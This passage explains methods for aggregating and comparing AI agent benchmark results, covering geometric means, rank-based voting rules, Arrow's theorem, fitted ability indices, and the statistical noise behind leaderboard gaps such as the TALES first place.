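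The drawback of the geometric mean is its extreme sensitivity to low scores. All the scores printed for 21-WN are multiples of 3.33, which would be consistent with 30 attempts, each scored as pass or fail. If so, DeepSeek succeeded six times and Claude four times. One more success would raise Claude's geometric mean from 36.1 to 37.8, a few hundredths of a point above DeepSeek's.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Every agent that Zhang and colleagues tested in the six-environment experiments scored 0 in 24-MM, so they would all tie at zero. Researchers can drop such a column, but doing so is unfair when only some of the agents score zero. The usual alternative is to *clip* the scores, which means raising any score below a chosen floor to that floor.

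Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, did this for 100 short video games. A language model rebuilt the games from popular titles on Apple's App Store and Steam, with people testing and correcting them. Seven models then played each game three times, and 106 people played ten games each. Each score is relative to the median person:

$$\text{Normalised score} = \text{clip}\Big(100\times\frac{\text{raw score}}{\text{human median}},\ 1,\ 10{,}000\Big).$$

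The best model had a geometric mean of 8.5. But every model scored below 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games, so the floor replaced about a third of each model's scores. Suppose a model scores 20 on 65 games and zero on the other 35. The same scores give a geometric mean of 3.1 with a floor of 0.1, 7.0 with a floor of 1, and 15.7 with a floor of 10.

The floor can also decide a ranking. Suppose one model scores 0 and 50 on two games and another scores 5 on both. With a floor of 1, the first model has the higher geometric mean, 7.1 to 5. With a floor of 0.1, the second leads by 5 to 2.2. A lower floor penalises complete failure more heavily. No floor is correct for every purpose, so researchers should show how the ranking changes with a few different ones.

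The abstract of *AI GameStore* describes the best models as scoring under 10% of the human average on most games, but that doesn't follow from a geometric mean of 8.5. The model in the example has a geometric mean of 7.0 and scores 20% on almost two thirds of the games. Ying and colleagues report that when models made progress, they usually scored 10–30% of the human median.

The low scores are out of date. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a harness that stores every image from a game and lets the model look back at earlier ones. With this harness, the model scored above the human median baseline on the ten AI GameStore games they tested.

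### Average rank, win rate and Borda count

Other rules discard the scores and keep only the order of the models in each environment. The simplest is to count the environments in which each model comes first, which voting theorists call the *plurality rule*. Three more popular rules use the full order. The *average rank* is self-explanatory. The *Borda count* gives a model one point for every model it beats in each environment. The *win rate* is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen model in a randomly chosen environment. With $m$ models and $n$ environments, Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, write it as

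$$w_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{model } i \text{ beats model } j \text{ in environment } k].$$

If there are no ties, win rate, Borda count and average rank always produce the same ranking, because a model with Borda count $B$ has a win rate of $B/(mn)$ and an average rank of $m - B/n$.

Ranks need no common scale, so a suite can combine success rates, F1 scores and rewards without rescaling them. But ranks ignore the size of a lead, so Claude's 19-point lead in 26-TA counts the same as its seven-point lead in 33-AD. A lead due to chance also counts as a full win. In TALES, GPT-5 nano's one successful ALFWorld episode is worth only 1.7 points, but it puts the model above the 26 configurations with no successes, about a third of the field.

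Ranks also depend on which other models are in the table. Between the two AutoEnv models alone, Claude has the better average rank, 1.42 to 1.58. Now add a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned and tested in the same six environments. Its mean score is only 25.1, and it trails DeepSeek in every environment where anyone scored above zero. The ranks become:

| | 1-ID | 19-AS | 21-WN | 24-MM | 26-TA | 33-AD | Average |
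|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |

Claude and DeepSeek are now tied, because Qwen beats Claude in 1-ID and pushes it to third. Adding a fourth row from the same experiments, a version of DeepSeek with rewritten agent code, puts the original DeepSeek ahead of Claude, with an average rank of 2.17 against 2.25, although neither model's scores have changed. Adding a model can also reverse an order under min–max scaling, but there it does so by changing the range of scores rather than the ranks.

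One way to avoid this is to compare models two at a time. Under *pairwise majority*, model A beats model B if A has the higher score in more environments, and no third model can affect the result. Claude beats DeepSeek by three environments to two. In TALES, the same rule puts GPT-5.1 ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra, even though Terra's average is slightly higher.

Pairwise majorities can form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three environments rank three models as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. A beats B in two environments, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so no ranking can agree with all three majorities.

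### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this difficulty has no general solution. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. If there are at least three models and three tasks, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.
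- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two models.
- No single task decides every comparison by itself.

Win rate and the Borda count violate the third condition, as the AutoEnv example shows. Pairwise majority violates the first. The theorem doesn't cover the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses the scores themselves, but the mean makes sense only if a point in one column is comparable with a point in another.

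Zhang and Hardt then measured how serious the problem is in practice. Their measure of *diversity* shows how much the tasks disagree about the ranking. If $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over the $n$ tasks and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums, it is

$$W = 1-\frac{12\sum_{i}(R_i-\bar R)^2}{n^2(m^3-m)}.$$

$W$ is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are random. The three AutoEnv models above have rank sums of 8, 8 and 14 over the five environments without a three-way tie, which gives a $W$ of 0.52.

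They define *sensitivity* as how far the overall ranking can move after a change that should not affect it. For rank-based benchmarks, the change is adding weaker models, and for averages, it is altering a task without changing the order of the models on it, such as by replacing some of the correct answers with random ones.

In seven benchmarks that use averages and eleven that use ranks, greater diversity went with greater sensitivity. None achieved a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between two useless benchmarks, one made of copies of a single task, which is perfectly stable, and one with random rankings, which is as diverse as possible.

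For averages, this result is less surprising than it sounds. If a fifth of a task's answers become random, every gap between models on that task shrinks by about a fifth, which is equivalent to reducing the task's weight. Weights matter more when columns rank the models differently. The measure also uses the most damaging combination of changes, so it describes a worst case. The result gives reason to expect that a varied suite won't have one robust ranking, but it doesn't justify removing varied environments from the suite.

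### When rankings can work

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks produce only some of them. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns in the rankings that guarantee a consistent result under pairwise majority.

One such pattern is *single-peakedness*, where the models can be placed in a line so that each voter has a favourite position and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. In the study, the voters are metrics rather than environments. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4-1106 was the most accurate model, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and GPT-4-0613 gave the shortest answers. The three metrics' rankings still fit the line GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5. The middle model beats each of the others by two metrics to one, so there is no circle.

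Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases across many combinations of models and metrics on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% when all three metrics measured accuracy, but 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Only half of 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, produced a consistent ranking, though a further 21 had one model that beat every other.

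This reply is consistent with the diversity result, because rankings combine well when the voters mostly agree. The environments in an agent suite may be less alike than three measures of accuracy, and the study didn't test environments as voters. But anyone can check whether the majorities in a published table form a circle. If they do, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. That shortlist is less satisfying than a single winner, but it avoids imposing an order that the results don't support.

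They also found that the dependence on other models changes rankings in real data. They ranked 15 models on history questions by their average rank in accuracy, speed and answer length, and Claude 3 Opus came ahead of GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Reversals of this kind occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

### How easily a developer can rig each rule

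A developer can raise a model's position by training it on a benchmark's own tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated the smallest number of tasks that would be enough to reach first place. They assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score there and changes nothing elsewhere. The table shows the result for the median model on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks:

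| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 28% of subjects | 54% of tasks |
| Median | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Win rate | 78% | 92% |

The mean is easy to rig because large gains on a few tasks can make up for a deficit on all the others. Suppose a model is ten points behind on the average of 24 tasks, a total of 240 points. Raising its scores on three tasks from 20 to 100 closes the gap. Those three tasks can add at most 12.5 percentage points to its win rate, which may be far too little to pass a model that beats nearly everyone.

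However, the median model is a poor guide to the real danger, because a developer with a mediocre model would have to cheat so much that it would be conspicuous. Models that could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer are more worrying. On BIG-Bench Hard, these make up 0.98% of models under the mean, 0.49% under win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, so pairwise majority is harder to rig than win rate for models near the top. The assumption of perfect scores also makes rigging look easier than it is, because training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and can harm performance elsewhere.

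HELM, a suite of language-model tests, originally used win rate because its metrics had different scales. Its 2025 successor, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score. Gordienko and colleagues report that it switched because win rate depended on which models were in the comparison and reacted strongly to small differences in scores.

### Fitted ability scores

The rules so far work best with a complete table, but *latent-ability models* can also handle tables with many gaps. They treat each score as the result of two hidden quantities, the LLM's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimate both from the available scores. Psychologists use similar methods to compare students who have taken different exams.

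The best-known example for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 5, GPT-5 (fitted ability 2.65) would score 85%, and the original GPT-4 (fitted ability 1.60) would score 3%.

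The fitting procedure chooses all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

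The dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible cells. The method fills the gaps using models that were tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 40% on a hard one, and neither has been run on the other benchmark. A third model, C, scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 30% on the hard one. C beats A but loses to B, so B has the higher ability despite having half of A's score. With slopes of 1, the difference in ability is 1.25 units. A plain average of the available scores would put A far ahead.

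The reliability of such a link depends on how many benchmarks the models share. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. That rule would exclude GPT-6 Astra, which has only a Jericho score in TALES. Scores are also unlikely to be missing at random. If developers mostly publish their models' favorable results, the fitted abilities will be too high, and the formula provides no way to detect this.

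Saturated columns cause fewer problems for fitted abilities than for an average. A small increase in ability changes the predicted score by $\alpha_b\,s(1-s)$ times that increase, where $s$ is the current score as a fraction. The effect is about thirteen times larger at 50% than at 98%. A benchmark that all the leading models have nearly mastered therefore has little influence on the differences between their fitted abilities, whereas including it in an average shrinks the gaps between their scores. The curve is also flat at the bottom, so when nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the scores contain little information about how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

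### The assumption of a single ability

The formula gives each model only one ability, so if the slopes are positive, the model with the higher ability should score higher on every benchmark. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 don't fit this pattern in AutoEnv. If all the slopes are equal, averaging the differences in log-odds, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, over the five environments with scores above zero puts Claude ahead by 0.13. DeepSeek's ten-point lead in 1-ID then counts as error in the fit.

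Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single ability score can't fully describe a model, and they looked at where predictions based on it fail. The fit is fairly good for benchmarks with more than 40 results, where it explains 81% of the variation in scores on average. On the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They see this as weak evidence that the developers have different priorities. Someone choosing an agent might learn more from these prediction errors than from the ability scores.

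A single score works much better for comparing models that are far apart. The fitted abilities explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that models can complete. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. But GPT-5 will score higher than GPT-4 on most benchmarks that measure general ability. The closer two models are, the more their order depends on their particular strengths and on which benchmarks the collection includes.

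The method also estimates an ability for each model, although the scores depend on both the model and its harness. Many of the scores in Epoch AI's collection come from outside sources that used different harnesses. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 with the official set-up and 99.00 with the harness that Han and colleagues built, which also allowed more actions. No single ability can explain both results, so the fitted value would depend on which one someone entered.

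The current index uses a different scale from the 2025 paper. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) describe a version based on about 165 models, with GPT-5 set at 150. On this scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. They used the index to measure how outdated the models in academic studies are, and found that the median study tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. A single number suits this purpose because they needed only a rough measure of the lag across thousands of studies, and no common benchmark covers all the models tested. The index can't show whether Opus 4.5 would do better than a model scoring 149 at household chores or in a web shop.

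### When the choice of rule makes little difference

In some tables nearly every reasonable rule gives the same ranking. The ranking of 13 models in *FinTrace* hardly changed under different weights, and taking the median of the nine metrics instead of the mean swaps only one pair, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose mean scores were 0.589 and 0.585.

Kendall's $\tau$ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs they order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so two rankings that differ on only one pair have a $\tau$ of (77 − 1)/78, or 0.974.

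Replacing the mean with the median changes the scores much more than the ranking. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gets perfect marks for efficiency and for avoiding repeated calls, apparently because it makes very few calls. Those marks raise its mean to 0.412, while its median is 0.288, but it ranks last on both. The ranking is stable because the nine metrics are computed from the same episodes and are mostly high for the same models.

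Language benchmarks with more varied tasks show less agreement. Rofin and colleagues compared the mean with other rules on GLUE, which had 30 systems, and on its harder successor SuperGLUE, which had 22:

| Kendall's τ with the arithmetic mean | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Borda count | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Plurality | 0.03 | −0.15 |

The very low values for plurality partly reflect ties, since most systems win no task. Even so, the human baseline on GLUE rose by up to 13 places under some rules. The top of the table changed less, with the Borda count and the mean sharing all of their top seven systems on GLUE and six of the seven on SuperGLUE. On these benchmarks, the mean was therefore a fairly safe way to find the leading group, but a poor guide to the exact order of the systems.

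## How much of a difference between models is noise

Claude Fable 5 leads the TALES table with 64.2, and Claude Opus 5 comes second with 63.9. Chance alone could produce a gap that small. A model may score differently when it plays the same game again, and other games from the same frameworks, or other frameworks, might suit one of the two models better. The right margin of error depends on which of these three sources of chance a reader wants to allow for.

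### Running the same tasks again

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary by chance. The study ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and repeated each combination ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, so a lead of two or three points between single runs may be luck.

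One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym harness, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. In five attempts at each task, it would solve about 15% of the tasks every time, fail 47% every time, and get mixed results on the other 37% or so, which cause the noise. Researchers would need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference between two agents this noisy.

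Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the noise, because the software and hardware that run the model still introduce small differences. It also cut DeepSWE-preview's score with the other harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Other benchmarks are less noisy. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, reports standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points for two models over three full reruns. When a language model judged the same episodes three times, the standard deviations were 0.9 and 0.8 points, so the judge may cause much of that variation. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

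### The choice of tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If an environment has $K$ tasks and the agent attempts each one $R$ times, the squared standard error of its score is

$$se^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{KR}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$ is the variance in the agent's true average score from task to task, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term. If the benchmark's tasks are the only ones that matter, the first term disappears.

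For DeepSWE-preview, rerunning the same 500 tasks gives a standard error of 1.5 points, and the choice of tasks contributes another 1.5. Because variances add, the combined standard error is 2.1 points. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. Here it is about one half.

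Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. The task variance is then 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the run variance falls to 0 but the task variance rises to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps, whereas five runs at the original temperature would cut the standard error by about a third.

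The simplest approach, as with the ALFWorld zeros, is to count all the runs of a task as one observation. Related tasks also need to be grouped. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 points, while *clustering* them by problem gives 1.62. In TALES, the nine versions of Simon Says should probably form one cluster.

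### One small environment can dominate the error

If the errors in $m$ environments are independent, the standard error of their equally weighted average is

$$SE = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} se_j^2}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time in each of five environments. Four have 400 independent episodes each, and the fifth has ten. The standard error of the success rate is 2.5 points in each large environment and 15.8 in the small one. The standard error of the plain average is 3.3 points, and the small environment accounts for 91% of the average's variance with only 0.6% of the episodes. Running unlimited episodes in the other four would only reduce the average's standard error to 3.2, but running 30 more in the small one would reduce it to 1.9.

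*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) gives a similar example with three sets of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model B is truly better than model A on the smallest set and equal to it on the others. B leads the average by 2.5 points, but the 95% interval for that lead runs from −1.0 to 5.9. The interval is this wide almost entirely because the smallest set has only 200 questions.

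The clear win for B comes from adding prior information that already favours B. This prior counts as 4,000 earlier answers per set, with B right on 52.5% and A on 50%. It would put B ahead by about 1.2 points even if both models had answered the same number of questions correctly in every set.

### Fixed environments or a sample

The formula for the average treats the environments as fixed. This is appropriate if the question is which model scores higher on TALES, or if a company will use an agent in exactly the environments it tested. A claim about text games in general, or about agents in general, treats the environments as a sample from a wider class. The uncertainty then also depends on how much the gap between two models varies from one environment to the next. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of those gaps,

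$$SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

When the five frameworks in TALES are weighted equally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads o1 by 6.7 points. The 95% margin from run-to-run noise is about two points, so Sonnet would almost certainly still lead if the same games were rerun. But the gap varies by framework, from a 55-point lead for Sonnet to a 23-point lead for o1. If the five are treated as a random sample of possible frameworks, the 95% margin is 36 points, and the interval runs from a 43-point lead for Sonnet to a 29-point lead for o1.

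The second interval is wide mainly because there are only five frameworks and their results differ, so running more episodes would barely narrow it. It is also only a rough guide, because the frameworks are not a random sample.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, much of the noise from the choice of tasks cancels out, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. A *paired comparison* uses the difference $d_k$ between the models' average scores on each task:

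$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(d_k-\bar d)^2}{K(K-1)}}.$$

Suppose one model solves 132 of 200 tasks and another solves 120, a lead of six percentage points. If their results differ on 16 tasks, with the first model solving 14 of those and the second solving two, the 95% interval for the lead is about 2 to 10 points. If their results differ on 80 tasks, with the first solving 46 and the second 34, the interval is about −3 to 15 points. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell which case applies, so researchers need to publish each model's result on every task.

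Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance. In one of his examples, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and he says pairing cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that run noise was usually larger than task noise once the comparison was paired. Averaging several runs therefore reduces the noise a great deal. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a difference between typical models has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

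Wang also gives a rule for estimating the noise from the scores alone. For one run of each model on $N$ pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of the gap is roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the success rate. For agents that solve about 79% of SWE-bench Verified, this is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.6 points (two standard errors) is weak evidence that one model is better.

### The stratified bootstrap

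Researchers often estimate uncertainty by resampling when the overall score is an average with complicated weights or a summary such as the interquartile mean. In a *stratified bootstrap*, a program draws runs at random, with replacement, separately for each task, then recomputes the overall score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting scores form a 95% confidence interval.

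The choice of what to resample should match the question:

| Question | What to resample |
|---|---|
| Would the result survive a rerun? | Runs within each task |
| Would it hold for similar tasks in these environments? | Tasks within each environment, along with their runs |
| Would it hold in other environments of this kind? | Environments, along with their tasks and runs |

With only one run per task, a bootstrap that resamples each task's runs returns the same score every time. The resulting interval has zero width, even though the score could change if the tasks were run again.

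In a 2021 study of Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues recommended resampling runs to calculate confidence intervals. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives each algorithm the equivalent of two to three hours of practice per game. Most published results on it came from three or five training runs. They had 100 runs of each algorithm, so they could check what such small studies would have found. The intervals worked well with as few as ten runs but were too narrow with three.

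Some published conclusions looked doubtful or wrong. Published scores put an algorithm called OTR ahead of one called DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. They also put CURL ahead of DER, while the new runs strongly favoured DER. The CURL error came from scoring rather than noise, because the CURL study had used the highest score during training instead of the score at the end.

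They also compared an algorithm with itself and found that the median scores could differ by as much as 20%, even with 100 runs on each side. It took about 25 runs to detect a true improvement of 25% in the median, and about 100 to detect one of 10%.

### When the average hides the spread

A standard error describes how precisely researchers know an average, not how much individual runs vary. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. In about two thirds of the cases, the scores didn't follow a normal distribution, and some distributions had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and the cluster of failed runs was more than one standard deviation from the mean.

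With a 30% failure rate, five runs would include no failures 17% of the time. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile scores as a share of the range of possible scores. On the 21 tasks where they compared four algorithms, this gap averaged 29% for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC, whose scores varied least.

Each of these runs trains a new agent, whereas a table of LLM agents usually repeats episodes with the same trained model. But episodes can also split into clear successes and failures, as GPT-5.6 Terra's probably did on Cooking Level 10.

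### How many tasks a decision needs

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, July 2026) studied how soon researchers could stop a benchmark and still reach the same conclusion as the full run. It replayed finished public results, revealing the tasks in many different orders.

At each stage, a program calculated the paired difference between two systems and resampled the tasks revealed so far. It named a winner only if at most 5% of the resamples gave a difference in the opposite direction and the revealed tasks covered every group, such as each code repository, roughly in proportion to its size. Huang considered a share of the tasks large enough if wrong decisions in either direction stayed within 5% and at most 25% of comparisons remained undecided.

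| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of systems | Pairs more than 5 points apart | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 84% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 278 | 6 | 83% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 496 | 78 | 77% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | 72% | More than 95% |

The last column is about which system scored higher, by any margin. On both SWE-bench sets, undecided comparisons were a bigger problem than wrong decisions. After a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, wrong decisions were already rare, but 94% of comparisons were still undecided. In SWE-bench Lite, 27% were still undecided after 95% of the tasks.

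Close scores are only part of the reason. With one fewer task required from each repository, 75% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite were enough to decide. Deciding whether one system led by more than five points was also easier, and 55% of the tasks were then enough.

Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 12% as much as the full set, but they never properly covered the different kinds of customer service and led to several wrong conclusions.

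Huang's percentages measure how well part of a finished run predicts the rest. They don't show whether the full result would be similar in a rerun or on new tasks.

### First place in TALES

The results for Claude Fable 5 come from only one seed, while those for Claude Opus 5 come from five. For each framework, Cui and colleagues publish the average of the standard deviations across seeds for single games. The score for a whole framework varies less than this, because good and bad luck in different games partly cancel out.

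For Claude Opus 5, the published figures are 3.9 in ScienceWorld, 3.5 in Jericho and 0 in the other three frameworks. Adjusting for the small number of seeds raises the first two to about 4.4 and 3.9. If every game within a framework varies equally, the standard deviation of the overall score from one seed is

$$\frac{1}{122}\sqrt{30\times 4.4^2 + 54\times 3.9^2} \approx 0.31.$$

The true figure is probably higher, because a few games may account for most of the variation. If only a quarter of the games vary, the figure doubles to 0.61.

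There is no standard deviation for Fable 5, so the best available assumption is that its scores vary as much as Opus 5's. The standard error of the gap between the two models is then between 0.34 and 0.67. The gap is 0.27 before rounding, so even with the smaller standard error, the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 0.9. If the two models were equally good at these games, Fable 5 would still lead by at least this much in a fifth to a third of such comparisons.

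First place is therefore undecided. Four more seeds for Fable 5 would make the comparison fairer but probably wouldn't settle it. If the true gap is 0.27, telling the models apart would take at least ten seeds of each.

Claude Opus 4.7 is more clearly in third place. It is 1.1 points behind Opus 5, or about three to six standard errors, so Opus 5 would very likely stay ahead in a rerun of the same games.

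### Leaving out one environment

Another check is to remove each environment in turn and recalculate the average. This shares the removed environment's weight among the others in proportion to their weights.

| Framework left out | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Fable 5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 63.9 | +0.3 |
| TextWorld | 61.0 | 60.7 | +0.3 |
| TextWorldExpress | 58.8 | 59.0 | −0.2 |
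| ALFWorld | 60.3 | 60.0 | +0.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 53.8 | +0.9 |
| Jericho | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

Fable 5 loses first place if TextWorldExpress is excluded, and ties with Opus 5 if Jericho is excluded. In TextWorldExpress, Opus 5 falls short by the equivalent of half a game. Its score there is the same for every seed, so more runs probably wouldn't close that gap. The gap's importance therefore depends on how much the reader cares about that particular game.

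A bootstrap can also give an interval for each model's rank. The program ranks the models in every resample and records how often each one finishes in each place. When Agarwal and colleagues did this for six simulated control tasks, most of the algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones their developers claimed to have beaten.

In TALES, GPT-5.6 Terra leads GPT-5.1 by about 0.1 points, but the standard error of that gap is at least 0.36 from run noise alone. GPT-5.1 is tenth in the table but could plausibly finish from eighth to eleventh in a rerun.

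### The best of hundreds of cells

The TALES table has 76 configurations and five frameworks, which makes 380 cells. Chance has probably exaggerated the most striking result among them.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases. The developers reran it six times, each time without one of the agents that act after the diagnosis. Removing these agents can't change the diagnosis, so every true difference in accuracy was zero. But each rerun generated the diagnoses again, and the largest change in accuracy was 2.4 points (p = 0.063). Read alone, that result would suggest that the removed agent had been lowering accuracy. If the six comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one result this extreme about a third of the time.

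The more agents a table compares, the more noise tends to inflate the top score. If ten identical agents each have a standard error of 1.5 points, the top scorer will land about 2.3 points above its true level on average. With 76 agents, the gap is about 3.6 points. Models with few runs are also more likely to appear at the top or bottom of the table, so a first place from a single seed deserves extra suspicion.

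The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A p-value has to be below 0.0083 with six comparisons, and below about 0.00013 with 380. Such a strict threshold will miss many real differences. Longjohn and colleagues make it less strict by comparing only the top few models, but choosing those models from the same scores brings back some of the bias. A cleaner method is to choose the leading models from the first set of runs and compare them using only new runs.
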